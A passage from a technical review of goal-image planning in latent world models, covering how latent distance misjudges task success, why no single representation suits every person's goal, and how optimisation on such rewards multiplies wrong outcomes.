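| 2 | 11% | 0.58 |
| 3 | 23% | 0.85 |

A linear probe would recover the state perfectly in every row. The row for $\alpha=1$ is the embedding that SIGReg aims for, with equal variance in every direction, and even there most of the distance comes from other features. Real encoders can store the state in more complicated ways. They can spread a position nonlinearly over many coordinates, which makes it affect the distance more than its two or three numbers would suggest.

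By the same arithmetic, if all 192 directions have a variance of 1, the expected squared distance between two unrelated images is $2\times192=384$, and the distance itself is about 19.6. For a Gaussian cloud, the standard deviation of the squared distance is only about 39, so most pairs of unrelated images lie almost equally far apart. Suppose one coordinate recorded a block's colour, with $+1$ for red and $-1$ for blue. Getting the colour wrong would add 4 to the squared distance, compared with the 384 expected between unrelated images.

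Singh found a plateau close to that level. On Two-Room, positions less than 20 units apart had an average latent distance of 15.9. Between 60 and 300 units, the averages stayed between 19.9 and 20.7, and beyond about 120 units they fell slightly, so moving away from the goal could lower the planner's cost. Singh doesn't explain the plateau, but embeddings with the distribution that SIGReg pushes them toward would produce a plateau.

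The embedding did contain the position, since a linear probe recovered it with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.992. Singh then scored plans by the distance between the probe's position estimates, and retrained nothing else. Success on goals 100 steps away rose from 26% to 88%, and from 14% to 70% with the weights that Maes and colleagues had released. The experiment covers only one very simple environment, but the improvement is hard to explain unless the original distance was the problem.

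### What happens when training corrects the distance

SCALE adds a term to LeWorldModel's training loss. At each step it draws 4,096 pairs of frames, half from within the same short clip and half from different recordings, and computes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}}=1-\operatorname{corr}\big(\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2,\ \lVert q_i-q_j\rVert^2\big)$$

Pairs that differ more in the task's state should then lie farther apart in the embedding. The state $q$ comes from the simulator and is needed only during training, so the planner still works from images and runs as fast as before.

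Hu and colleagues also trained a control that used the same state information differently. A small extra network had to predict $q$ from the embedding, which improves decoding but doesn't require the state to affect the latent distance. Each cell in the table below gives the rank correlation between latent and state distance on held-out frames, followed by planning success with one of two search methods, averaged over five search budgets.

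| Task | LeWorldModel | With the decoding control | With SCALE | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13, 63.9% | 0.18, 69.1% | 0.77, 68.3% | 0.70, 51.7% |
| Reacher | 0.18, 78.8% | 0.17, 80.0% | 0.53, 81.4% | 0.46, 73.3% |
| Cube | 0.00, 64.3% | 0.03, 68.4% | 0.56, 70.8% | 0.46, 62.5% |
| Two-Room | 0.41, 82.5% | 0.41, 83.3% | 0.77, 92.7% | 0.85, 98.2% |
| PointMaze | 0.52, 80.9% | 0.52, 78.7% | 0.80, 83.4% | 0.50, 90.4% |

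LeWorldModel's correlations are low on the manipulation tasks, Push-T (pushing a T-shaped block into place) and Cube (moving a cube with a robot arm), although linear probes recovered the blocks' positions with an $R^2$ of at least 0.96. SCALE raised success on all five tasks, by an average of 5.2 points with one search method and by between 0.3 points (Reacher) and 11.7 points (Two-Room) with the other.

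The decoding control barely changed the correlations, and its average gain was 1.8 points. The exception was Push-T, where the control did slightly better than SCALE with both search methods. Hu and colleagues suggest that knowing the block's pose precisely may matter more on that task. The control had the best probe results for position and angle there, and its predictions were slightly more accurate.

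On Cube the control achieved 4.1 of SCALE's 6.5 points, perhaps partly because LeWorldModel had lost a feature. Two numbers describe the gripper's angle, and the probes could not recover one of them from LeWorldModel ($R^2$ below zero). Both additions to training raised that $R^2$ to about 0.99. So LeWorldModel's correlation of 0.00 on this task probably reflects some missing information as well as low leverage.

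Two other groups had better results from decoding losses. *PhyLatent* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) added only a state-prediction loss to LeWorldModel, and success on Two-Room rose from 83% to 96%. Hu and colleagues' control had gained less than a point there. On Reacher, the same loss cut success from 82% to 67%. Zeng and colleagues gave the loss more weight on Two-Room and applied it to predicted embeddings as well as encoded ones, which may explain some of the disagreement with Hu and colleagues. Improving what a probe can read evidently can help a planner, sometimes a lot, but not reliably.

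On Push-T, DINO-WM's distance tracks the state far better than LeWorldModel's, but DINO-WM succeeds less often, so the correlation between distance and state doesn't measure how well the whole system performs. DINO-WM's prediction error on that task, relative to the spread of its embeddings, was eight times as large as LeWorldModel's.

### A high or low correlation can mislead

*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (Zhu, Penachio and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where low correlation coincided with failed planning. A red ball moves only when the agent pushes it, while a white ball bounces around on its own. The agent has to bring the red ball to a target without hitting the white one. LeWorldModel's latent distance had a rank correlation of 0.40 with differences in the white ball's position and −0.0008 with differences in the red ball's. With targets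 four steps away, planning succeeded 1.1% of the time.

An inverse model would probably make the opposite mistake, keeping the ball the agent controls and neglecting the other. Qiao and colleagues argue that prediction losses can favour features that persist on their own, because the effects of actions may depend on complicated interactions with the state.

During training, Zhu and colleagues added a small network that had to recover the balls' outlines, encoded as sums of sines and cosines. The red ball's correlation rose to 0.43 and success to 92.4%. They didn't report a probe of the original embedding, so the red ball's position may have been missing from it altogether. That would explain why a decoding loss changed the distance so much here and so little for Hu and colleagues, because adding a missing feature to an embedding necessarily gives that feature some effect on the distance.

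On the standard tasks, however, Zhu and colleagues found high success rates despite near-zero correlations. LeWorldModel succeeded 85% of the time on Reacher with a correlation of 0.01, and 66% of the time on Cube with a correlation of 0.02. This is probably because the correlation covers random pairs of images, which are mostly far apart, while these tests start close to the goal. Singh's measurements fit this explanation. The correlation between latent and true distance was 0.67 among positions less than 20 units apart, and at most 0.13 in every band beyond 40 units.

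A false success happens near the goal, where a high overall correlation is weak reassurance. Large differences between scenes can dominate the correlation, while the question for the agent is whether one small difference registers. Hu and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the planner's choice can be than the best candidate:

$$\text{excess}\le 2s_q\sqrt{M(1-\rho)}$$

Here $M$ is the number of candidates, $\rho$ is the correlation between their squared latent distances and squared state distances to the goal, and $s_q$ is the standard deviation of the squared state distances. This version of the bound assumes perfect predictions. With 300 candidates and a correlation of 0.9, it allows an excess of 11 standard deviations, which rules out very little. Only a correlation extremely close to 1 would guarantee a good choice.

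### Telling a bad distance from bad search or bad prediction

A planner can fail because the distance is a poor measure of success, because it never tried a good action sequence, or because the world model mispredicted that sequence's result. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates search failures from scoring failures using tasks with a known solution. It scores that solution with the planner's cost function. If the solution has a lower cost than every candidate the planner tried, the paper counts a search failure, because the planner would have picked the solution had it found it. Otherwise, the paper counts a scoring failure.

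With DINO-WM on Push-T, 29 of 34 failures were search failures. On Metaworld, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, all 67 failures were scoring failures. Consistent with this diagnosis, quadrupling the search raised successes on Push-T from 62 to 70 out of 96, while successes on Metaworld went from 45 to 43 out of 112.

The planner scores predicted outcomes, so a scoring failure could still come from the predictor. To check this, Jia and colleagues ran the plans in the simulator, encoded the real final images and recomputed the distances. On Metaworld, a randomly chosen success then had a smaller distance than a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time, compared with 54% for predicted outcomes, where chance is 50%. The distance was therefore mostly sound on Metaworld, and the scoring failures came mainly from inaccurate predictions.

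That is good evidence for the distance between DINOv2 features on these tasks. It doesn't carry over to LeWorldModel, which uses a different encoder, or to features other than position. Success on Metaworld meant that the object and the robot's hand ended within 5 cm of their goals, so a run that ended with the wrong colour would still have counted as a success.

Zeng and colleagues found a case of each kind for LeWorldModel on Cube. They restored the simulator to the moment of a failed decision, then ran both the failed plan and an alternative the search had considered. The costs below are squared latent distances to the goal, so the successful plan should have the lower cost.

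| Case | Image or prediction scored | Failed plan | Successful plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad distance | Real outcome | 207.37 | 345.24 |
| Bad prediction | Real outcome | 227.16 | 81.32 |
| Bad prediction | Predicted outcome | 2.87 | 55.00 |

In the case where the distance was wrong, the failed plan left the cube 10.00 cm from its goal, while the alternative left it 1.49 cm away, well within the 4 cm that counts as success. The distance ranked the failed result as closer to the goal, so no threshold can accept the good result without also accepting the bad one. The arm's pose doesn't explain this error, because the successful result was also closer in a measure of the full physical state, which includes the arm. If the embeddings had the spread that SIGReg is designed to produce, a cost of 345 would be nearly as high as the cost for an unrelated image.

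Once the robot has acted, it checks for success by comparing two real images. A bad prediction may have led it to that scene but no longer affects the comparison, so a false success at this point can come from a bad distance but not from a bad prediction.

Zeng and colleagues also measured how often such reversals occur. For a given frame, they picked one frame from the physically nearest quarter of their sample and one from the farthest quarter, then checked whether the far one was also farther in the embedding. Guessing would fail half the time. Their other two measures take orderings that the encoder gets right and count how often a change in appearance, or the predictor, spoils them. On Cube the failure rates were:

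| What goes wrong | LeWorldModel | PhyLatent |
|---|---|---|
| The far state is not farther in the embedding | 45.5% | 32.8% |
| A change in brightness, tint or pattern spoils a correct ordering | 19.6% | 11.0% |
| The predictor spoils a correct ordering | 14.5% | 7.7% |

PhyLatent trains the encoder to predict the physical state and ignore changes in appearance, and adds several losses that shape the predictions. Planning success on Cube rose from 69.7% to 81.7%. LeWorldModel's 45.5% on the comparisons is close to guessing, though the measure may exaggerate the problem. The same measure gave 47.7% on Two-Room, which is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.41 that Hu and colleagues found there. Zeng and colleagues rescaled every embedding to the same length first, which may partly explain the discrepancy. With PhyLatent, nearly a third of the comparisons on Cube still came out wrong.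 When Zeng and colleagues removed one of the prediction losses, fewer comparisons came out wrong, but planning success fell.

### Tipped cups

Haidong Hu (2026), in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, studied a simulated cup that slides along a table and can tip over permanently if the agent pushes it hard. Hu trained the same small encoder with LeWorldModel's objective and with two other defences against collapse, then plotted the embeddings of upright and tipped cups along the two directions of greatest variance. In all three plots the tipped cups were mixed in with the upright ones. Those two directions affect the distance between embeddings most, so whether the cup was upright apparently made little difference to the distance along them, even if other directions recorded it. Given a photograph of an upright cup as its goal, an agent using such an embedding might accept a cup lying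 on its side in the right place.

Planning worked well when the goal was three steps away. When it was forty steps away, the three encoders failed in 38% to 52% of trials with the cup and 41% to 76% of trials in a grid world with a cliff, mostly through accidents the agent couldn't undo.

The planner scored every possible sequence of three actions, so it couldn't have missed a good one of that length. Hu then replaced the learned predictor with the true physics, and LeWorldModel still failed 54% of the time with the cup and 42% at the cliff. Those failures came from the distance, at least for a planner that looks only three steps ahead. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) also reports failures on distant goals when the dynamics are exact. There, switching from squared Euclidean distance to cosine distance left the planner's range unchanged for four of five encoders and extended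 it only somewhat for the fifth.

Hu's alternative, Sense, trains the encoder to pick out, from a batch of frames, the one that came later in the same recording. It uses a distance that depends on direction:

$$d(x\to y)=\sum_i \max(0,\;y_i-x_i)$$

In the recordings, a cup sometimes tips over but a tipped cup never becomes upright again, so training makes the distance from tipped to upright large. The planner adds the distances in both directions, so a tipped cup scores badly against an upright goal. At forty steps, Sense failed in 0% of trials with the cup and 1% at the cliff. It still failed in 33% of trials in a pendulum task, where the farthest goals were only fifteen steps away. When Hu trained the same loss with a symmetric distance, a third of the cup trials ended with the cup on its side. All four environments are tiny, with images of 32 by 32 pixels.

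### Someone has to name the features

SCALE and PhyLatent correct the distance for a list of variables that a person chose. For Cube, SCALE's list has nine numbers, which describe the gripper's position, angle and opening and the cube's position. PhyLatent's has 28, including the arm's joint positions and velocities. Hu and colleagues also tried the simulator's full state in place of their shorter lists, and average success changed by at most 2.6 points. An engineer with a simulator can therefore list more variables than the task seems to need. But neither list for Cube includes the cube's colour.

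Leaving a feature off SCALE's list can train the encoder to ignore it. Suppose two frames match on everything on the list, but the cube is red in one and blue in the other. The state distance is zero, so the loss pushes their embeddings together. PhyLatent goes further and treats colour as mere appearance. During training, it randomly shifts the brightness and colour channels of whole images and penalises the encoder if the embedding changes. Both methods could therefore make an agent better at putting the cube in the right place but more likely to accept a cube of the wrong colour.

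LeWorldModel may give colour little weight even without these additions. Maes and colleagues changed an object's colour partway through a video and measured how far the next embedding was from the predicted one. The error rose, but not significantly. When they moved objects to random places instead, the error rose significantly in all three environments. A sudden change of colour is as unpredictable as a sudden jump, so the weaker response suggests that colour moves the embedding less.

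Methods that learn from the order of frames don't need a list. Singh also used a small network's estimate of temporal distance as the planning cost, which raised success on distant Two-Room goals from 26% to 98%. With the weights that Maes and colleagues released, success rose only from 14% to 34%, because their predictor's errors made the network's estimates less accurate. Sense also learns from order, and it could learn to represent colour if the training recordings show blocks of different colours. A block keeps its colour throughout a recording, so colour would help to identify the later frame.

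## Why no representation ignores the right things for every task

All the training methods described so far discard or shrink some feature that a person might care about. No method can ignore only the right features for everyone who supplies a goal image, because people disagree about which features matter and the image doesn't show which ones a particular person cares about.

### One photograph, two people

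Suppose Ana and Ben each give a robot the same photograph of a red block on a tray. Ana wants a block of any colour on the tray. Ben is sorting blocks by colour and wants a red one there. If the robot puts a blue block on the tray, it succeeds for Ana but fails for Ben.

The robot judges success using some function $V(s,g)$ of the current state $s$ and the goal image $g$. Ana and Ben supplied the same $g$, and the tray is in the same state $s$, so the robot reaches the same judgment for both. But one of them would count the result as a success and the other wouldn't, so the robot is wrong about one of them.

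This argument holds for any encoder, distance or threshold. It holds even if the robot knows $s$ and $g$ perfectly, so a sharper camera or a larger network wouldn't help. Guessing doesn't help either. If the robot reports success with probability $p$, it is wrong for Ben with probability $p$ and for Ana with probability $1-p$, so the two error probabilities always add up to 1.

Letting each person set their own success threshold could solve this case, with a loose threshold for Ana and a strict one for Ben, but it fails when two people rank outcomes in opposite orders. Suppose Cara sends the same photograph because she wants the red block out of its box and anywhere on the table. She would accept a red block beside the tray but not a blue block on it, and Ana would accept the reverse. A threshold can work for Ana only if the blue block on the tray is closer to the photograph than the red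 block beside it, and for Cara only if it is farther away.

The same contradiction appears in human judgments of similarity. *Identifying Ambiguous Similarity Conditions via Semantic Matching* (2022) notes that workers who choose the image closest to a given one may each judge by a different aspect, and that a single embedding fails when their comparisons conflict.

### Merging two states, or merging none

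If an encoder gives two different states the same embedding, no threshold can separate them, even for a person who photographs one as the goal and would not accept the other. To avoid this for every possible goal, an encoder must give every state a different embedding. Every change in the light or the arm's angle then changes the embedding at least slightly. Any tolerance for these changes has to come from the distance and the threshold, where Ana and Ben's disagreement comes up again.

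Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, define nuisance, sufficiency and minimality relative to a task. A nuisance is a variable that affects the image but carries no information about the task. A representation is sufficient if it keeps all the information the image contains about the task, and a sufficient representation is minimal if no other sufficient representation keeps less information about the image. They prove that, when the image determines the answer to the task, a sufficient representation is as insensitive to nuisances as possible if and only if it is minimal.

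The best representation for one person can therefore be a bad one for another. Suppose a block is equally likely to be on or off the tray and, independently, equally likely to be red or blue. Ana's minimal representation records only whether the block is on the tray. Ben's verdict depends on both position and color, and a quarter of all scenes satisfy him, so his verdict has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Ana's representation supplies only 0.31 bits of that information.

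### Counting the tasks that a representation gets right

Suppose a scene has $n$ features, each with two possible values. A person's task is the subset $S$ of features that must match the goal image. The representation encodes a subset $R$, and the agent reports success when every feature in $R$ matches the goal image.

If a feature is in $S$ but not in $R$, the agent wrongly counts a state as a success when only that feature is wrong. If a feature is in $R$ but not in $S$, the agent rejects a state that differs from the image only in that feature, although the person would accept it. The agent is right in every state only if $R=S$. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, so each choice of $R$ is right for only one of the 1,024 possible choices of $S$.

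Real encoders weight features rather than including or excluding them. We can still define $R$ as the set of features that each push the latent distance over the threshold when only that feature is wrong. The same argument then shows that $R$ must equal $S$.

How often a reported success is false depends on how many relevant features the representation misses. Suppose each missed feature independently matches the goal image half the time. Missing one relevant feature then makes half of the reported successes false, and missing two makes three quarters false. In general, the share is $1-2^{-k}$ for $k$ missed features. The share is smaller when the right value is more common. If the goal is a red block and nine in ten blocks within the robot's reach are red, ignoring colour makes only one in ten reported successes false.

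Checking more features reduces false successes but makes the agent reject more good results. Averaged over all 1,024 tasks, and with random values for the features that nothing constrains, the error rates are:

| Features checked, out of 10 | Reported successes that are false | Good results that the agent rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 44% |
| 5 | 76% | 76% |
| 8 | 44% | 90% |
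| 10 | 0% | 94% |

These figures follow from one calculation. An unchecked feature is relevant in half the tasks and wrong half the time, so it makes a reported success false with probability one quarter. With $r$ features checked, the share of false successes is $1-(3/4)^{10-r}$. By the same reasoning, the agent rejects a share $1-(3/4)^r$ of good results.

### The ugly duckling theorem

The counting example assumes a list of ten features. In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved a theorem that rules out the most obvious neutral measure of overall resemblance, which is to count everything that two things have in common. An agent therefore can't use that count, in place of a list, to decide whether something is sufficiently like the photograph. Blumson reconstructs the proof in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*

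A predicate is anything that can be true or false of a thing. If there are $m$ complete descriptions, exactly one of which is true of any given thing, then each predicate amounts to the set of descriptions under which it is true, so there are $2^m$ predicates. A predicate is true of two things with different descriptions if its set includes both descriptions. Each of the other $m-2$ descriptions can be in the set or out of it, so $2^{m-2}$ predicates are true of both things. By the same count, $2^{m-2}$ are true only of the first and $2^{m-2}$ only of the second. Any two things with different descriptions therefore share exactly a third of the predicates that are true of at least one of them, whether they are two swans or a swan and an ugly duckling.

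If a block can be red or blue and on or off a tray, there are four complete descriptions of it and 16 predicates. A red block on the tray and a blue block on the tray share four predicates: "on the tray", "on the tray or red", "on the tray or blue", and the predicate that is always true. A red block on the tray and a blue block off it also share four, including "red and on the tray, or blue and off it", though they differ in both color and position.

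The same count applies to goal images. Suppose a task is any set of acceptable states that includes the photographed one. Every other state belongs to exactly half of these sets. If all such tasks were equally likely, the photograph would carry no information about whether any other state is acceptable, even one that differs from it by a single shadow. Resemblance to the photograph becomes useful if someone first chooses ten features and each task requires some subset of them to match. A state that differs from the photograph in $k$ of those features is then acceptable for a fraction $2^{-k}$ of the tasks.

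The standard objection is that predicates don't deserve equal weight. Things can really resemble each other in being red, while "red and on the tray, or blue and off it" is a contrivance. Some philosophers therefore count only a "sparse" set of genuine properties. Blumson argues that several versions of this idea don't work. If only complete descriptions count, two different things never share a property. The philosopher David Armstrong's influential version includes combinations such as "red and square" but excludes negations and "or" properties, and it implies that each thing has at most one property. Blumson prefers to keep all the predicates and weight them by how natural or important they are.

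Philosophers disagree about where such weights come from. Blumson contrasts David Lewis, who thought that some properties are objectively more natural than others, with Nelson Goodman, who thought that importance is subjective. The encyclopedia article *Natural Properties* describes a view close to Goodman's, that people who rank properties by naturalness are projecting their own concerns onto the world. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, traced his theorem to logic and language, and grouped it with Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a made-up colour word that applies to green things examined before some date and to blue things not examined before then.

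A robot's designer doesn't need to settle this. The objection does defeat the absurd conclusion that everything is equally similar, if something supplies the weights. But objective weights wouldn't be enough for goal images, because colour may be as natural as any property and Ana still doesn't care about it.

### Why one tolerance produces both errors

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies a similar problem in image classifiers. To stop attackers from fooling a classifier with tiny alterations, engineers often train it to keep its answer when an image changes by less than some amount $\varepsilon$, usually measured on the pixels.

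Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with a human judge if every image is closer to all the images in its own class than to any image in another class. They prove that building such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. With an aligned distance, one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify every image, because the nearest example would always have the right label.

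Without alignment, no choice of $\varepsilon$ is safe. Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the size of the smallest change that alters an image's true class, and suppose some harmless change is larger. A classifier that tolerates changes only up to $\varepsilon^*$ can still misclassify the image after the larger harmless change. If it tolerates more, it will ignore a change that alters the true class.

Researchers tested this by altering images of handwritten digits, within a fixed limit, to try to make people see a different digit. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an ordinary network agreed with the new human label on 51% of the images where the change worked. Five networks designed to resist small changes each agreed on between 8% and 27% of those images.

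A mathematical proof guarantees that another network will keep the correct original label on at least 87% of test images after any change within the same limit. The network agreed with people on 12% of 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand. The proof is correct, but the limit allows changes large enough to turn one digit into another.

Small objects make the problem unavoidable for pixel distances, because covering one up changes the image only slightly. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph in which a pineapple has replaced a goldfinch, next to a copy of the original with faint random noise that changes the pixels by the same total amount. A classifier whose output stays the same under every change of that size must give the pineapple image the same label as the original goldfinch photograph.

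Networks agreed with people more often when they were also trained on slightly rotated and shifted digits, although those trained to resist large changes still did worse than the ordinary network. The extra training helped because it added something the researchers knew about the task, namely that a small rotation doesn't change which digit an image shows.

A learned distance can be much better aligned than pixel distance, but only with a particular judge. To match Ana's verdicts, a distance must rate the blue block on the tray as closer to the photograph than the red block beside the tray. Cara's verdicts require the opposite, so no distance is aligned with both.

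### When relevant and unwanted features go together

Even for a single person, correlations in the data can make it hard to keep one feature and remove another. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, calculated the limits. Let $Y$ be a relevant feature and $A$ an unwanted one, both with two values that the image fully determines, and let $Z$ be the representation. If $Z$ must carry no information about $A$, the most it can keep about $Y$ is

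$$H(Y)-\Delta\,H(A),\qquad \Delta=\lvert P(Y{=}1\mid A{=}0)-P(Y{=}1\mid A{=}1)\rvert$$

where $H$ is entropy. If $Z$ must keep everything about $Y$, the least it can reveal about $A$ is the mutual information $I(A;Y)$.

Suppose that half the blocks are cubes and half are cylinders, and that a person cares about colour but not shape:

| Cubes that are red | Cylinders that are red | Most colour information without revealing shape | Least shape information when keeping all of colour |
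|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 75% | 25% | 0.5 bits | 0.19 bits |
| 90% | 10% | 0.2 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 99% | 1% | 0.02 bits | 0.92 bits |

In the third row, a representation can reach 0.2 bits by recording "red" for 10% of the cubes and 10% of the cylinders, "blue" for another 10% of each, and nothing for the remaining 80% of blocks. Its output then reveals nothing about the shape, but it seldom reveals the colour either.

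These limits are less damaging for goal images than they look. Zhao and colleagues require the representation to be statistically independent of the unwanted feature, which is stricter than requiring it to stay the same when that feature changes. An embedding that records only colour stays the same when someone swaps a red cube for a red cylinder, so an agent using it would never penalise the wrong shape. The embedding still carries some information about shape, because most red blocks are cubes, but this correlation does the agent no harm.

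Training an encoder until nothing in the embedding can predict shape is dangerous when shape and colour are correlated, because it removes most of the colour information too. To train an encoder that keeps colour but ignores shape, an engineer needs enough red cylinders and blue cubes in the data to separate the two features. If colour and shape are independent, as in the first row, the trade-off disappears for this person, but someone else may still want the cube, which an encoder that ignores shape can't distinguish from a cylinder of the same colour.

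### Different tasks need different invariances

Ericsson and Gouk (2021), in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, measured how much the choice of invariance matters on real images. They trained the same contrastive network, MoCo, with three sets of augmentations. One encoder saw only changes of layout (crops and mirror images), another saw only changes of appearance (colour shifts, greyscale and blur), and the default encoder saw both. They then froze the encoders and fitted a simple linear model for each task. The scores below are accuracies for the recognition tasks and shares of variance explained for the others:

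| Task | Default | Layout changes | Appearance changes | All three joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Recognising flowers | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Locating facial features (300W) | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Locating facial features (CelebA) | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Estimating body pose | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The encoder trained to ignore colour shifts did worst on flowers and best on 300W, where the exact position of each facial feature matters. The evidence that this encoder is better for spatial tasks in general is weaker, because its lead over the default encoder was small on CelebA and the default did better on body pose.

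Concatenating the outputs of all three encoders gave the most consistent results, with an average score over six tasks of 0.71, compared with 0.67 for the default encoder. Concatenating three separately trained default encoders gave 0.69, so about half of the gain may come from using three networks. But on 300W, three default encoders reached only 0.52, compared with 0.65 for the mixed set, so the variety of invariances helped there.

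A goal-image agent wouldn't automatically get the same benefit. The linear model learned from labels which parts of the joined vector to use for each task, whereas latent distance would combine the differences from all three encoders, whether or not the person cares about them.

In *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026) prove that an idealised two-copy objective keeps the patterns that stay most stable between altered copies of an image, and that a task survives to the extent that its answer can be expressed in those patterns. They tested several encoders on 40 yes-or-no attributes of face photographs. With a moderate number of dimensions, the embeddings captured nearly all of the signal for the most recoverable attributes, but the average over all 40 was lower, so a good result on one attribute is weak evidence of good results on the others.

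### Real tasks are not spread evenly

The counting example unrealistically treats all 1,024 tasks as equally likely. People who photograph a block on a tray usually care about the block and seldom about its shadow. An engineer who knows what people tend to want can choose an encoder that suits the task far more often than one time in 1,024.

The improvement depends on how predictable people are. Suppose that feature $i$ is relevant with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. The best fixed choice is to check every feature with $p_i$ above one half, and the probability that this set is exactly right is

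$$\prod_i \max(p_i,\,1-p_i)$$

If the engineer guesses correctly 90% of the time for each of ten features, the whole set is right for 35% of tasks, rising to 90% of tasks at 99% per feature. These figures assume the guesses are independent. Real preferences are correlated, so the true figures could be higher. For example, someone who cares about a block's left-right position probably also cares about its front-back position.

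A sensible default is useful, and the standard augmentations provide one, chosen mainly for recognising objects. But the encoder will still be wrong for people with unusual wishes. If 95% of the people who send the photograph of the red block want a red one, the best fixed verdict on the blue block is "not done". This is wrong for the other 5%, and the agent can't tell who they are. An average success rate over common tasks hides these errors.

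### Keeping everything and selecting later

A stronger reply is that the encoder can keep as many features as possible, and a later step can select the ones that matter for the task.

This works in practice for comparing images. Veit, Belongie and Karaletsos (2016), in *Conditional Similarity Networks*, trained a single embedding that stores different kinds of similarity in separate dimensions, and a mask for each kind that selects and reweights the relevant dimensions. This method predicted which images were more alike with higher accuracy than separate networks trained for each kind of similarity.

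*CLAY* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does the selection without extra training. It starts with the shared image and text embeddings of a model such as CLIP. When a user enters a condition such as "colour", a language model writes a set of related phrases, and CLAY finds the main directions in which the embeddings of those phrases differ. It then corrects for the offset between images and text, projects the image embeddings onto these directions, and compares the results. The stored image embeddings stay the same, so switching from "colour" to "category" requires only a new projection.

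Invariance can wait until after encoding, as the reply says, but CLAY computes similarity from two images and a condition that the user supplies. If Ana enters "location" and Ben enters "location and colour", the agent receives different inputs and can give each of them the right verdict. The same-image argument ruled out verdicts based on the state and the image alone, so it does not cover this method, which adds the condition as a third input.

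Selection also can't recover a feature that the encoder has lost, which may be what happened with some of the CLIP-blind pairs.

Without a selection step, the extra features in a richer embedding can outweigh the one that matters. Labelled examples could show the agent which direction to use, but a goal image supplies only one example of success and none of failure. Luthra and colleagues consider embeddings with $r$ uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, and a yes-or-no feature that splits the images evenly and that a linear model can read perfectly. They prove that a classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearer average has an expected error of at most $(r-1)/m$ after seeing $m$ examples of each class. With 192 coordinates, this bound guarantees an expected error below 10% only after more than 1,900 examples of each class. It is a worst-case bound, and far fewer examples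 may be enough in practice.

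## What optimization does with states that are wrongly scored as successes

Even the best encoder will score some states as successes that are wrong for some people. If the agent's behaviour never changed, it would report false successes at a steady rate. But engineers also use the score as a reward, and training on it changes how often the agent reaches those states. A planner that searches for low latent distances can select them without any training, and can also select plans whose outcomes its world model predicts wrongly.

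### Equal scores for right and wrong outcomes

Engineers who fine-tune a policy usually want it to earn more reward without moving far from its original behaviour. A common way to do this is to choose the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\parallel\pi_0)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\pi_0$ is the initial policy. A small $\beta$ makes it cheap to move away from $\pi_0$, which means strong optimization.

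*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability of the attempt $y$. Add a multiplier for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero. Then $\log\pi(y)$ equals $\log\pi_0(y)+r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant, so

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

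In other words, optimization multiplies the probability of each attempt by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

Suppose that a goal-image reward can't tell the blue block on the tray from the red one. It gives both outcomes a reward of 1 and everything else 0. Both probabilities then grow by the same factor, and the ratio of wrong to right never changes. If the initial policy gets the right outcome 17.2% of the time and the wrong one 14.1% of the time, the formula gives:

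| Strength of optimization ($1/\beta$) | Reported success | True success | Wrong block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.3% | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| 1 | 55.3% | 30.4% | 24.9% |
| 2 | 77.1% | 42.4% | 34.7% |
| 4 | 96.1% | 52.8% | 43.3% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 54.9% | 45.0% |

True success levels off near 55%, because $17.2/(17.2+14.1)\approx0.55$. It triples before then, so an engineer who measures only true success would think the training was going well. Tracking the share of reported successes that are false wouldn't reveal the worsening problem either, because that share is 45% in every row. The engineer would have to count the wrong blocks to see that they have also tripled.

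Real training may not keep the ratio constant. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward itself pushes a policy towards a single outcome, and that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure. In the simplest case, gradient ascent adjusts one number per outcome, and a softmax turns those numbers into probabilities. The gap between the numbers for two equally rewarded outcomes then changes at a rate proportional to the difference between their probabilities, so the ratio shifts further towards the more common outcome. This would help here because the right outcome starts out more common, but it would hurt if the wrong outcome started out more common.

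### When the wrong outcome is easier to reach

If the initial policy places the blue block more often, perhaps because it lies closer to the arm, true success has a lower ceiling. A policy that starts by placing the right block in 5% of attempts and the wrong block in 25% levels off at 17% right.

Speed also matters when the agent collects reward at every step, as with the reward of $-D$ that Nair and colleagues used. Suppose an attempt lasts 50 steps and $D$ is 1 until the robot has placed a block. The robot can place the blue block in 10 steps, which leaves $D$ at 0.2, or the red block in 40 steps, which brings $D$ to 0. Placing the blue block earns a total of $-10-40\times0.2=-18$ and placing the red block earns $-40$, so the agent gets more reward for placing the wrong block even though the distance ranks the two final states correctly.

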